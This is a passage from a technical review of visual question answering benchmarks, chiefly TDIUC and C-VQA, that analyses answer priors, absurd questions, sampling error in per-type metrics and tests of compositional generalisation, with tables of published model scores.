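| RAU | 84.26 | 67.81 | 41.04 | 59.00 | 23.99 |

The MLP beats MCB without attention by 1.87 points on simple accuracy but trails it by 4.88 points on arithmetic MPT. Its lead on simple accuracy comes entirely from absurd questions, where it scores 95.96% and MCB scores 83.44%. Since absurd questions make up 22% of the dataset, that gap adds about 2.8 points to the MLP's overall score, and MCB is slightly ahead on the remaining questions overall. RAU's lead over MCB with attention on simple accuracy also comes from absurd questions.

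The scores for individual types show where the image helps:

| Task type | Blind | MLP | MCB with attention | MCB with attention, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object presence | 69.06 | 92.33 | 93.64 | 93.64 |
| Absurd | 96.71 | 95.96 | 84.82 | 84.82 |
| Colour | 37.60 | 53.64 | 68.54 | 49.40 |
| Counting | 44.51 | 51.12 | 51.01 | 20.80 |
| Subordinate object recognition | 21.40 | 80.55 | 85.54 | 23.22 |
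| Scene recognition | 53.18 | 91.45 | 93.06 | 38.53 |
| Positional reasoning | 14.23 | 21.87 | 35.40 | 10.76 |
| Sport recognition | 18.87 | 90.24 | 92.77 | 75.38 |
| Other attributes | 36.13 | 41.79 | 56.72 | 15.09 |
| Activity recognition | 10.81 | 39.22 | 52.35 | 48.47 |
| Sentiment | 52.84 | 58.33 | 66.25 | 20.41 |
| Utility and affordance | 16.37 | 13.45 | 35.09 | 26.20 |

On counting, no model was more than seven points above the one that saw only the question. Attention raised MCB's accuracy on colour by 11.6 points but its simple accuracy, measured over all questions, by only 2.7. Kafle and Kanan built TDIUC to expose such differences. They had hoped that NMN's step-by-step design would help with positional reasoning, but it scored 27.92%, below MCB. They suspect that its parser caused the low score, since in one question it took "left" for the past tense of "leave".

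The blind model scored 69.06% on object presence, although "yes" and "no" are equally common across that question type. The answers are not balanced for each object, so the object's name can still help predict the answer. Adding the image to the linear model raised its presence score by just 0.37 points. A linear model adds up evidence from the question and the image separately, so it cannot learn that a dog in the image means "yes" only if the question is about dogs. The MLP can combine the two, and it scored 92.33%.

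### Rare answers

MCB with attention scores 93.06% on scene recognition, but its accuracy falls to 38.53% when every answer counts equally. Four answers cover over 85% of scene recognition questions, and the two most common are "no" and "yes", because they include questions such as "Is this rainy?". Accuracy on sport recognition falls much less, from 92.77% to 75.38%.

Kafle and Kanan read a large fall in a model's score after normalisation as a sign that it relies on answer statistics. By that measure, RAU relies on them more than MCB with attention does for object recognition, where it is 0.57 points ahead before normalisation and 1.55 points behind after it. For counting, RAU relies on them less, so neither model is consistently more reliant on common answers.

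Rare answers might also be harder in themselves, or have too few training examples. TDIUC-Tail, a subset made to test this, contains only questions whose answers occur fewer than 1,000 times. It has 46,590 training and 22,065 test questions, with no absurd or presence questions. One copy of MCB was trained on all of TDIUC and another on the rare answers alone, and both were tested on the rare answers. The copy trained only on rare answers had about 4% as many training questions, but its arithmetic MPT was 51.61%, against 37.66% for the other. Its accuracy on colour questions was 84.34%, against 6.83%.

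"An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms" concludes that MCB can learn rare answers but favours common ones because that maximises overall accuracy. The result supports this, since a lack of examples cannot explain why removing most of the training data helped. But the second copy, trained only on rare answers, also had fewer answers to choose from. If "white" and "black" were too common to be in its training data, it only had to choose among a few rare colours, which is easier than choosing among sixteen. Restricting the first copy to rare answers at test time would have shown how much of the gain came from this. Not every question type improved much. Utility questions rose from 16.67% to 17.59%, which is what one more correct answer out of 108 would produce.

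### Absurd questions

An absurd question is about something not in the image, such as the colour of a horse in a photograph without horses. The correct answer is "does not apply".

To make the absurd questions, the program listed objects absent from a photograph, found real TDIUC questions about them, and chose three at random. It excluded yes/no and counting questions, presumably because "no" and "zero" would be sensible answers. Because the questions are reused, the same wording can be a genuine question for one photograph and an absurd one for another, and the two cases can be distinguished only by looking at the image.

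A blind model, which receives only the question, has to give the same answer whether or not the question makes sense for the photograph. "Does not apply" is the more common answer, so the model gets 96.71% of absurd questions right, but only 6.77% of the same questions when they are asked about photographs where they make sense.

| Model | Absurd questions | The same questions when genuine | Average of the two |
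|---|---|---|---|
| Blind linear model | 96.71 | 6.77 | 51.7 |
| Linear model with the image | 96.98 | 34 | 65.5 |
| MCB without attention | 83.44 | 62.44 | 72.9 |
| MCB with attention | 84.82 | 68.83 | 76.8 |

The two linear models score highest on absurd questions, but the average reverses the order. The average still understates how well the stronger models distinguish absurd questions from genuine ones, because a model can recognise that a question is genuine and still name the wrong colour.

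Absurd questions also affect training. When Kafle and Kanan left them out of the training data, the linear model's accuracy on activity recognition doubled, from 24.16% to 48.55%, and its average over the 11 types other than absurd rose from 51.45% to 57.03%. The model had been labelling genuine questions as absurd. The same average rose by only about two points for MCB without attention.

TDIUC's standard scores do not include accuracy on the genuine versions of the absurd questions. A model that answers "does not apply" too readily loses points on other question types, but the scores do not separate these losses from other mistakes. The MLP and RAU both score 96% on absurd questions, which could reflect good judgement about the image or a habit of rejecting questions.

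### A model trained on other data

One of Kafle and Kanan's experiments involves a real change of distribution. They gave TDIUC's object presence questions to the version of MCB with attention that had won the 2016 VQA Challenge, which was trained on VQA v1 and Visual Genome. It got 86.3% of the questions right when the correct answer was "yes" and 11.2% when it was "no". The average of the two is 48.8%, slightly worse than chance. If the model gave only "yes" and "no" answers, it answered "yes" slightly more often when the object was absent than when it was present.

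The same design trained on TDIUC scored 95.02% on the "yes" questions and 92.26% on the "no" questions, so the design could do the task. The model trained on VQA v1 had learned to favour "yes" because that is the usual answer to "Is there a" questions in that dataset.

Models collapsed in a similar way on VQA-CP v1, but that shift was artificial. Here the training data had not been rearranged, and the test answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no". Priors were not the only thing that changed, since the questions came from templates and the absent objects were chosen to be plausible. Still, the result is good evidence that a prior learned from ordinary data can seriously harm performance on other data. It has little bearing on TDIUC's usual scores, which come from models trained on TDIUC itself.

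### How much 171 questions can change the score

Utility and affordance questions count for a twelfth of MPT. Every utility score Kafle and Kanan report corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 171 (for example, MCB without attention scores 33.92%, or 58 correct answers), so the test set must contain 171 such questions. Each correct answer to one of them adds 0.05 points to arithmetic MPT.

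If the questions are independent, the standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). MCB with attention has an accuracy of 0.35 on utility questions, so the standard error for that type is 3.6 points, which alone gives arithmetic MPT a standard error of 0.30 points. Adding the other eleven types raises this only to about 0.35 points, assuming that a third of each type's questions are in the test set. The standard error of simple accuracy is about 0.05 points, a seventh as large.

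An error of that size does not undermine the finding that MCB without attention beats the MLP on MPT. The gap is 4.88 points, and it would still be 3.5 without utility questions. But MCB with attention leads RAU by only 0.09 points. It answered 60 utility questions correctly and RAU answered 54. If RAU had answered two more of them correctly, it would have been ahead. Kafle and Kanan correctly note that RAU scores lower on all the metrics that correct for bias, but on MPT the difference is too small to rank the two models. Both models answered the same questions, so some of the sampling error cancels when they are compared, but not nearly enough to make a difference of two answers meaningful.

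Harmonic MPT is even more sensitive, because low scores influence it most and utility scores are low. For MCB with attention, sampling error on utility questions alone adds about 0.9 points of uncertainty. The MLP is better than the linear model with the image on most question types, but its harmonic MPT is lower, at 42.80% against 44.13%, because it answered 23 utility questions correctly and the linear model answered 42. On the other 11 types alone, the MLP would lead by about 53% to 48%.

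N-MPT also groups the same 171 utility questions by answer. A model that always gives the most common utility answer has a normalised accuracy of 1.22%, or 1 in 82, so there are 82 distinct answers, with about two questions for each. If an answer occurs only once, getting that question right adds 0.1 points to arithmetic N-MPT.

Reporting the scores for all 12 types, with the number of questions in each, avoids most of these problems. A larger set of utility questions would also help, but someone would have to write them because templates cannot produce them.

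### Templates and the choice of types

Kafle and Kanan used several templates for each task, including eight for counting. Training and test questions come from the same templates, so a model can learn how each kind of question is worded and which answers it can have. The 1,286,624 questions generated from COCO have only 108 distinct answers. High accuracy on presence or counting questions is therefore weak evidence that a model would understand the same questions worded differently.

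The answers also helped to define some of the types. An imported question was classed as sport or activity recognition only if its answer was one of nine common sports or fifteen common activities, and as counting only if its answer was a number from 1 to 16. Some types therefore have few possible answers, while positional reasoning has 1,300. A score of 50% means something different in the two cases, but MPT gives them equal weight.

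Other researchers have divided questions differently. *Task Formulation Matters When Learning Continually* (2022) uses five types: counting, colour, scenes, subcategories and actions. *Supplementary File of Re-evaluating Continual VQA* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts VQA v2 into eight types and GQA into seven. One of the eight VQA v2 types, which TDIUC lacks, is "commonsense", made up of questions with prefixes such as "can you" and "does the".

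The choice of question types can decide a close ranking. RAU would beat MCB with attention by 0.24 points of arithmetic MPT if utility questions were left out, but MCB with attention would win by 1.1 points if absurd questions were left out instead. No choice of types is neutral, because weighting them equally treats each ability as mattering as much as any other. Someone building a system for blind users might reasonably care more about counting and positions than about sport.

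### TDIUC in recent research

TDIUC is now used mainly as a source of labelled questions and occasionally as a diagnostic test. Kabir and colleagues list it as one source of the questions in TallyQA, a later benchmark for counting. Its task types also suit research on continual learning, in which a model must learn from one dataset after another without forgetting the earlier ones.

*Decouple Before Interact* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned TDIUC into a benchmark called CL-TDIUC. In one version the kinds of question change between training stages, and in another the kinds of image change. Three existing methods, each allowed to store 2,000 old examples, averaged 63 to 66% when the questions changed and 74 to 75% when the images did. The stages differ in difficulty, so the gap does not prove that new questions are harder to learn than new images. Unlike the original benchmark, CL-TDIUC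 changes the distribution during training.

Several continual-learning studies from 2026 use VQA v2 instead. *MacVQA* divides it into ten tasks, and *Vision-language Incremental Learning with Dual Class-individual Memory* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) divides it into eight by the kind of object in the question. *Re-evaluating Continual VQA* criticises continual-VQA benchmarks for keeping the answer priors within each task the same in training and test, because models can then score well by memorising answers. TDIUC's split has the same weakness.

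Large models have brought TDIUC back into use as a test of separate abilities. Lu, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Modal LLM Evaluation*, gave it to twelve language models that accept images, all released in 2023 or 2024. They compared them with MuRel, a 2019 model trained on TDIUC that had the best earlier result. Four of their results illustrate the range:

| Model | Arithmetic MPT | Utility | Absurd | Object presence | Scene recognition | Counting |
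|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Gemini-HD | 74.86 | 72.51 | 77.99 | 92.40 | 82.11 | 55.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 74.10 | 76.02 | 68.14 | 92.07 | 84.29 | 54.93 |
| GPT-4o | 67.12 | 73.68 | 99.45 | 77.81 | 67.67 | 56.14 |
| MuRel | 71.56 | 21.43 | 99.80 | 95.75 | 96.11 | 61.78 |

Mini-Gemini-HD has the highest MPT of the thirteen models, 3.3 points above MuRel, but that lead depends on utility questions, which count for a twelfth of the score. It beats MuRel by 51 points on them, which contributes 4.3 points to the difference in MPT. Without them, MuRel would be ahead by 76.1% to 75.1%. The 51-point gap is too large to be sampling error, so the large models are better at these questions, probably because they learned what objects are for from data other than TDIUC, which has only 350 training questions of this type.

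The earlier problem with absurd questions also recurred. BLIP2, the weakest of the twelve models, scored 99.87% on them but only 5.70% on colour and 7.15% on counting, as a model might if it rejected most questions regardless of the image. GPT-4o scored 99.45% on absurd questions but only 77.81% on object presence. Lu and colleagues suggest that the LLaVA models did worse on absurd questions because they describe things that are not in the image.

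The models were tested on a sample of the questions to save time. Their scores for activity and sentiment are all multiples of half a point, which is consistent with 200 questions of each type. With samples that small, and 171 utility questions, MPT has a standard error of nearly half a point, while the two best models are only 0.76 points apart.

The comparison with MuRel is also unequal, because MuRel had learned TDIUC's templates and answer frequencies from more than a million examples, while most of the large models had no such training. Its 14-point lead over Mini-Gemini-HD on scene recognition could come from better recognition or from having learned which few answers are most common in the dataset. Normalised scores would help to separate the two, since favouring common answers raises the score much less when every answer counts equally.

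## C-VQA: asking for new combinations of known concepts

TDIUC's random split allows the same question with the same answer to occur in both training and test, which C-VQA prevents. Agrawal and colleagues built C-VQA to test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In their example, the training data includes orange safety cones and green plates. A compositional model can then answer "green" to "What color are the safety cones?", although that question never had that answer in training.

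Two later datasets have almost the same name. *What If the TV Was Off?* (2023) introduced a C-VQA of counterfactual questions, and *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a CVQA with questions such as how many plates there would be if two more were added. Scores on either do not measure performance on the dataset discussed here.

### Sorting questions by their words

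Like VQA-CP v1, C-VQA rearranges the 369,861 training and validation questions of VQA v1. The procedure has three steps:

1. Reduce each question to a list of concepts by dropping minor words and putting the rest in dictionary form. "What color are the cones?" and "What is the color of the cones?" both become "what, color, cone".
2. Group the questions that have the same reduced form and the same correct answer.
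3. Put each group as a whole in training or test, with the same kind of greedy procedure as VQA-CP.

The groups in C-VQA are much smaller than in VQA-CP. Questions about white plates and white dogs, which VQA-CP keeps together, belong to different groups in C-VQA and can go to different sets.

C-VQA has 246,574 training questions and 123,287 test questions. As in VQA-CP, the two sets share photographs. Of the 123,287 photographs, 118,663 appear in the training set and 86,700 in the test set, so about 95% of the test photographs must also appear in training with other questions. To check whether this makes the test easier, Agrawal and colleagues split VQA v1 at random, allowing photographs to appear in both sets, and a simple network gained only about one point.

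The overlap between training and test changed as follows:

| | VQA v1 | C-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Test question-answer pairs also found in training | 32.49% | 0% |
| Test question strings also found in training | 46.06% | 37.76% |
| Distinct test concepts found in training | not reported | 73.5% |
| Test concepts found in training, weighted by frequency | not reported | 98.8% |

More than a third of the test question strings therefore also appear in training, but never with the same correct answer. A model that has memorised "green" as the answer to "What color is the plate?" will get that question wrong whenever it appears in the test.

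The last two rows differ because the missing concepts are rare. They make up 26.5% of the distinct test concepts but only 1.2% of the occurrences, so a concept found in training appears on average about 30 times as often in the test set as a missing one. Some concepts are bound to be missing, since a word that occurs in only one group cannot be in both sets. The missing concepts have little effect on the overall score, because if a question and its answer contain four concepts on average, at most about 5% of the test pairs include a missing one.

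C-VQA is a poor test of composition for rare concepts. A question about a concept missing from training tests whether the model knows the word at all. Even a concept that counts as covered may have occurred only once in training, which is hardly enough to learn what it looks like. When a model gets such a question wrong, the cause could be the unfamiliar concept or the new combination.

### How much the scores fell

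Agrawal and colleagues trained five models on each split. One of them, Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention (HieCoAtt), weights the words of the question as well as the regions of the image. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on VQA v1, then on C-VQA.

| Model | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with the image | 54.23 → 46.69 | 79.81 → 70.60 | 33.26 → 29.76 | 40.35 → 31.83 |
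| NMN | 54.83 → 49.05 | 80.39 → 72.96 | 33.45 → 31.02 | 41.07 → 34.49 |
| SAN | 55.86 → 45.25 | 78.54 → 66.96 | 33.46 → 24.30 | 44.51 → 33.19 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.09 → 50.12 | 79.81 → 71.11 | 34.93 → 30.48 | 45.64 → 38.31 |
| MCB | 60.97 → 54.15 | 81.62 → 71.33 | 34.56 → 24.90 | 52.16 → 47.84 |

Every model lost between 6 and 11 points overall, far less than on VQA-CP. NMN lost the least overall because it lost less on yes/no and number questions. The "other" column contains questions about colours, objects and rooms, where combining concepts matters most. On these questions NMN lost 6.6 points and MCB lost 4.3, so NMN's smaller overall loss is not clear support for its modular design.

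### Failures on rooms and daytime

Accuracy fell most on questions with particular opening words. On questions that begin "what room is", it fell by 40.73 points for SAN, 33.28 for NMN and 32.56 for HieCoAtt. "Living room" is never the correct answer to these questions in training, so the models tended to give answers that were correct in training, such as "kitchen". The simple network and MCB did worst on questions that begin "is it", losing 29.52 and 30.77 points. The correct answer to these questions changed from "no" in training to "yes" in the test.

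In the first case, the models seem to have tied a set of answers to a particular wording, which is the kind of prior that VQA-CP targets. This explains the case better than a failure of composition does. The training set contains "living room" as an answer to "Which room is this?", so the models had learned to name living rooms when asked about the room. The only new combination was "living room" with "what" instead of "which", and the two questions mean the same thing.

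For yes/no questions, composition and priors cannot be separated, because a new combination of question and answer is also a reversal of the prior. All the "yes" examples of "Is it daytime?" form one group and all the "no" examples form another. If the question occurs in both the training and test sets, its answer must therefore be "no" throughout training and "yes" throughout the test, or the other way round.

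It is also doubtful whether "daytime" and "yes" form a combination in the same sense as "plate" and "red". A model can find red in a photograph, while "yes" only confirms that the rest of the question is true. The definition is still reasonable if a model that knows what daytime looks like, and has learned from other questions when to say "yes", should be able to put the two together. GVQA handles yes/no questions this way. But the training questions about daytime would show the model only scenes where the answer is "no", so it would have to learn what daytime looks like from other questions.

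Colour questions could separate the two explanations better. If a model calls red plates green or white, the colours of plates in training, it is probably following a prior about plates. If its errors are spread over colours that plates never had in training, it more likely failed to recognise the colour. Agrawal and colleagues report the models' wrong answers only for the wordings with the largest losses, and those answers followed the training data.

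### Whether C-VQA changes the answer priors

The C-VQA paper reports that the answers to questions with a given prefix differ significantly between training and test, but the later VQA-CP paper, by the same four people, reports that they do not change much. It adds that models relying on priors can therefore still do well on C-VQA, and it reuses the tennis and skiing example for VQA-CP v1.

A direct measurement would settle the matter. For each prefix *t*, the total variation distance between the two answer distributions is

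*d*(*t*) = ½ Σ*ₐ* |P_train(*a* | *t*) − P_test(*a* | *t*)|.

This measure is 0 when the answer distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. In VQA-CP it is 1 for every prefix found in both sets, and under a random split it is close to 0 for common prefixes. Averaging it over the test questions of C-VQA would show whether that dataset is closer to VQA-CP or to a random split. A simpler check is to score a baseline that gives the most common training answer for each prefix. This baseline's score fell sharply on VQA-CP v1. Neither paper reports C-VQA results for this baseline or for a blind network.

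The published scores still provide some evidence that C-VQA did not reverse most of the priors for yes/no and number questions. On VQA v1, adding the image to a blind network raised accuracy only from 79.05% to 79.82% on yes/no questions and from 33.70% to 33.87% on number questions, so the network with the image was answering both kinds almost entirely from the wording. The same design scored 70.60% and 29.76% on C-VQA. It could hardly have scored that high if most of the priors had been reversed, as they were in VQA-CP v1, where it scored 34.53% and 11.40%.

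The later description therefore seems right for most yes/no and number questions. The earlier one may be right for the "what" prefixes it lists as having changed: "what sport", "what animal", "what brand", "what kind", "what type" and "what are". The way the groups are formed could explain the difference. Many "what sport" questions are presumably variants of "What sport is this?" and have the same reduced form. All the "tennis" answers to that question then go to the same set, which is enough to change the prior for the whole prefix. A prefix such as "is the" covers thousands of different questions, whose groups go to both sets, so their effects on the prior largely cancel out.

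### Why matching words is a weak test of novelty

C-VQA's rule applies to the whole list of words in a question and its answer, so the same pair of concepts can still appear in both training and test. This could not happen in the pool of ten questions described earlier, where each object and colour occurred together in only one question, but real questions are more varied. VQA v1 contains the question "Where is the pink hat?". If that question is in training, "pink" and "hat" occur together there, even if every "What color is the hat?" with the answer "pink" is in the test set. Adding one word to a question also makes it count as new. "What color is the big plate?" has a different reduced form from "What color is the plate?", so one can be in training and the other in the test set with the same answer.

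A shared word also does not guarantee a shared visual concept. The red of hair looks little like the red of a stop light, and "orange" can be a fruit. A model that has learned "red" from stop lights may fail on red hair because it has not learned what that shade looks like, which is a problem of recognition. Conversely, an unfamiliar pair of words may describe a familiar sight. Nearly all the test photographs also occur in training, so a model may already have processed the photograph of the red plate while answering a question about something else.

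An early attempt to improve C-VQA scores involves several of these problems. In *The Promise of Premise*, Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017) extracted the facts that a question takes for granted. For example, "What brand of racket is the man holding?" implies that the image contains a man and a racket and that the man is holding the racket. They turned such facts into simple questions with known answers, such as "Is there a man in the image?" ("yes"), to teach each concept directly rather than only as part of a longer question. They generated 527,274 of these questions from the C-VQA training set, and in their main comparison added only those whose answers were among the 1,000 most common.

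| Model | C-VQA | C-VQA with added questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network with the image | 46.69 | 47.85 |
| HieCoAtt | 50.17 | 49.98 |
| NMN | 49.05 | 48.43 |
| MCB | 50.13 | 50.57 |

Only the simple network gained more than half a point. It gained the most on yes/no questions, 1.9 points compared with 0.7 on "other" questions. The full set of generated questions includes 387,941 with the answer "yes" and none with "no". Since the "is it" questions were answered "no" in training and "yes" in the test, part of the gain may come from making "yes" more common.

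The added questions may also have undone part of the split. The procedure generates "What is the color of hat?", with the answer "pink", from "Where is the pink hat?", and the split may have reserved that question-answer pair for the test. Mahendru and colleagues describe a filter that removes generated questions too similar to their source questions, but it would not catch pairs that match a test question.

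Their table also gives MCB 50.13% on C-VQA without the added questions, four points below the 54.15% in the original paper, while their figures for the other three models agree with it to within 0.05 points. This discrepancy is unexplained, and it affects the ranking of models. If the lower figure is right for the same version of MCB, that model lost more accuracy on C-VQA than any other, instead of less than most.

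### Swapping colours in generated scenes

Researchers can control which combinations are new by generating the images. CLEVR contains computer-rendered images of cubes, cylinders and spheres, with automatically generated questions, and its CLEVR-CoGenT version tests models on new combinations. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two sets of colours. A model is trained only on condition A, so its training images contain red objects and cubes but no red cubes, which appear only in condition B.

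This design avoids the problems with words, since "red" refers to the same rendered colour on every object. It does not remove priors, because a model can learn that cubes are never red in condition A, just as it can learn that plates are never red. Any test that holds back a combination changes the prior for that combination, but a good design can keep the broader priors the same. If cubes and cylinders are equally common, every colour is as frequent in B as in A, so a drop in accuracy cannot come from a change in overall colour frequency.

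Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, collected results for ten models trained on condition A. These five show the range:

| Model | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 |
| MDETR | 99.8 | 76.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 78.8 |
| LXMERT | 99.1 | 86.7 |
| DEAL | 99.2 | 88.2 |

DEAL, their own method, swaps the internal representations of concepts between training examples and requires the output to change in proportion. It has the highest score in condition B, but it still loses 11 points because of a change that people would handle easily. NS-VQA loses the most, although it answers by running an explicit program for each question. The programs work the same way in both conditions, so NS-VQA probably fails to recognise the swapped objects.

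Du and colleagues also tested models on new combinations in the wording of questions, using GQA-SGL, a set of 200 new questions about real photographs. DEAL scored 61.4% and MDETR 59.0%. With so few questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference is too small to show that either model is better.

More recent models still have trouble with some simple combinations. Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, tested whether models could pick the right label for scenes rendered in the CLEVR style. When a picture showed one object and the options included every colour and shape, ViLT, a pretrained model that processes images and text together, scored 94.71% on familiar combinations and 77.18% on new ones after fine-tuning. A classifier based on the image generator Stable Diffusion scored 97.16%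 and 99.47%. All the tested models did poorly at telling left from right when the options included familiar combinations. Including these options shows whether a model is biased towards combinations it has seen before, a bias that could also affect VQA models when they select from a fixed list of answers.

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) describes a new controlled test of this kind. It generates images and questions from permitted combinations of object properties to compare ways of representing an image.

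### Measuring how new the combinations are

C-VQA's training and test sets share no question-answer pairs, but that count can be misleading. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues developed a more informative measure for text. They divide each example into atoms, the basic parts, and compounds, the ways the parts combine. In a good test, the training and test sets should have nearly the same distribution of atoms but very different distributions of compounds.

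To compare two distributions, let *pₖ* be the share of item *k* in training and *qₖ* its share in the test set. The divergence is

*D* = 1 − Σ*ₖ* *pₖ*ᵅ *qₖ*¹⁻ᵅ,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For atoms they set α to 0.5 and keep the divergence at or below 0.02. For compounds they set α to 0.1, which makes it matter more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it does.

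For example, suppose that half the plates in the test set are red and half are green. If 1% of the training plates are red, the compound divergence is 0.13. If none are, it rises to 0.46. Even a few red plates in training therefore lower the divergence sharply, which is appropriate for a test of whether a model can handle red plates without having seen any.

Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to a dataset of questions that a model must translate into database queries. One common way to make a test "compositional" is to keep every question pattern in the test set out of training. They found that this gave a compound divergence of just 0.005, because the smaller combinations inside the patterns were almost the same in the training and test sets, even though no complete pattern was shared. They then searched for splits that maximised compound divergence and reached about 0.7. Three kinds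 of neural network that scored over 97% on a random split scored between 15% and 19% on these splits, even with about 96,000 training examples.

C-VQA's zero overlap applies only to complete patterns, so it doesn't establish how new the smaller combinations are. The full measure can't be used on VQA v1 because it requires the rules that generated each question, and people wrote the VQA v1 questions freely. A rough version could instead count how often each pair of content words occurs together in the training set and in the test set.

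### Skills applied to new objects

*Separating Skills and Concepts for Novel Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead defines the parts by what a question requires. It distinguishes skills, such as counting or naming a colour, from the concepts they are applied to, such as cars. A model that can count animals and recognise vehicles should be able to count vehicles. These skills resemble TDIUC's task types, and questions with the same VQA-CP prefix can need different skills.

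They removed the answers to all training questions that combined a certain skill with a certain concept, then tested models on VQA v2 questions with that combination. The combination no longer includes the answer, so pairs such as "is it daytime, yes" are irrelevant. Most priors also remain intact. For example, "2" is still a good guess for "how many" questions about any object.

Two modular networks, XNM and StackNMN, scored 57.27% and 57.67% overall. Three transformers trained without extra data scored between 59.47% and 62.82%, and the paper's own training method raised the best of these to 64.32%. Designs that explicitly divide a question into steps therefore did worse than designs that do not, which is further reason to doubt that NMN's small loss on C-VQA reflects an advantage of modular design. The main comparison does not include the same models trained *with* the missing answers,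 so it ranks the models on new combinations but does not show how much accuracy each one loses because the combinations are new.

The distinction between skills and concepts has also proved useful for choosing training data. In *Concepts or Skills?*, Bai, Cui and colleagues (2025) chose data for a vision-language model by its similarity to a benchmark in either skills or visual concepts. With 5% of the available data, matching skills gave 50.8% on OK-VQA, a test of outside knowledge, and matching concepts gave 43.2%. On VQA v2, matching concepts was slightly better.

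### New words and new structures

Bogin, Gupta and colleagues (2021) object in *COVR* that C-VQA divides the data by questions and answers and ignores what the questions mean. Their own benchmark consists of generated questions about sets of up to five photographs. Each question has a program that represents its meaning, such as "find the dogs, keep the black ones, count them", so they can hold back combinations of operations as well as combinations of words.

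They also include two controls that C-VQA lacks, a model that sees only the question and a model trained on the same amount of data with the combinations left in. The second control shows how hard the test questions are when the combinations are not new. The scores below are for VisualBERT, a pretrained model.

| What the training data lacks | Question only | Without these combinations | With these combinations |
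|---|---|---|---|
| 65 pairs of words | 47.5 | 69.3 | 71.0 |
| 20% of program structures | 43.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 |
| "All" with a complex description | 50.8 | 57.7 | 77.3 |

The model's score fell by only 1.7 points on new pairs of words, but by 12 points on new program structures, where it did only 5.7 points better than the model that never saw an image. An example from the last row is "All computer mice that are on a mouse pad are black", where the model had seen "all" only with simple descriptions such as "All birds are black".

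C-VQA mostly tests the easier of these, since it requires new combinations of words and not new structures. The COVR result may also overstate the model's ability, because its pretraining could have included some of the 65 pairs. But Bogin and colleagues ensured that each word occurred at least 50 times in training, which avoids C-VQA's problem with rare concepts. Once a model has learned the individual words well, a new pairing seems to add little difficulty.

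Their results include a more extreme version of the "what room is" failure. When the training set had no questions of the form "Is the towel that is on a floor pink?", accuracy on such questions was 0.0%, while the model without images scored 49.6%. The training set did have questions such as "Is the table that is under donuts dark or tan?", whose answer is one of the two words offered. The model had probably learned to answer anything phrased this way with an attribute, so it never gave a yes/no answer.

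### Combinations of words and objects

C-VQA tests new combinations only in questions and answers, but images can also contain them. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Sourced Compositional Generalization in Visual Question Answering*, built GQA-MSCG to include new combinations in both text and images. Every word and object in a test example must occur in the training data, but at least one pair must be new, whether two words, two objects in the image, or a word and an object. The 35,000 questions come from the GQA dataset and are split equally into seven test sets, which cover these three kinds of pair and their mixtures.

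| Model | New pair of words | New pair in the image | New pair across the two | All three | Average of all seven sets | Ordinary GQA test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 74.78 | 72.18 | 73.36 | 69.78 | 72.41 | 70.27 |
| Qwen-VL | 72.24 | 65.54 | 69.06 | 66.32 | 68.49 | 54.98 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.36 | 71.52 | 72.60 | 67.60 | 70.46 | 64.26 |

Li and colleagues conclude that current models have trouble with complex combinations, because accuracy falls as more kinds of new pair occur together. But all three models score higher on GQA-MSCG than on the ordinary GQA test, whose questions were not selected for novelty. The two tests draw on different parts of GQA, so their questions may differ in difficulty for other reasons. Questions with several kinds of new pair may also be longer or have more crowded images. Measuring the effect of novelty itself would require versions of the same questions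 in which the pairs are familiar.

The definition of a pair is also very broad. In the question "Are the jeans different in color than the flowers?", the new combination is "jeans" and "flowers". A model needs to find each object and compare their colours, and it is not obvious that having seen the two words together would help. A new pair of objects in the image may be irrelevant to the question. Li and colleagues also propose a training method that retrieves other examples of each word and object. It raised Qwen-VL's average on GQA-MSCG by 3.0 points and its ordinary GQA score by 1.1. For CFR the gains were 1.8 and 1.4, so much of its improvement may have little to do with new combinations.

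## What passing one test and failing another shows

Neither of the re-split datasets, C-VQA and VQA-CP, quite isolates one ability. If a model does well on C-VQA and badly on VQA-CP, we therefore can't conclude from those results alone that it can combine concepts but relies too much on priors.

### Where the two re-splits overlap

VQA-CP puts all questions with the same prefix and the same correct answer in the same set, either training or test. No test question therefore appears in training with the same answer. For example, if "What color is the plate?" has the answer "red" in the test set, it never has that answer in training. A model that gets a test question wrong may have followed a prior, or it may have failed because the combination of question and answer was new.

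A question-answer pair in VQA-CP's test set may not be new by C-VQA's stricter standard. C-VQA reduces "What color are the cones?" and "What is the color of the cones?" to the same three words, so it keeps them in the same split if they have the same answer. VQA-CP can put one in training and the other in the test set, both with the answer "orange", because their prefixes differ. A model trained on VQA-CP may therefore have learned about orange cones from a differently worded version of the test question.

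Nor does a new pair in C-VQA require a change in priors, as the earlier pool of ten questions illustrates. For a test question about a red plate, the possibilities form a grid:

| | "Red" equally common in training and test | "Red" much rarer in training |
|---|---|---|
| Training includes red plates | Ordinary split | None of the three benchmarks' splits |
| Training has no red plates | C-VQA, ideally | VQA-CP |

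VQA-CP differs from the ordinary split in two ways: the answers to each type of question occur with different frequencies in training and testing, and some test questions and answers combine concepts in ways that are rare or absent in training. A drop in accuracy from the ordinary split to VQA-CP could therefore come from either change. C-VQA helps separate them because it should change only the combinations. None of the three tests changes only the answer frequencies, but TDIUC's normalised accuracy comes close, since it counts rare answers as much as common ones without removing them from training.

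### Four models on the same questions

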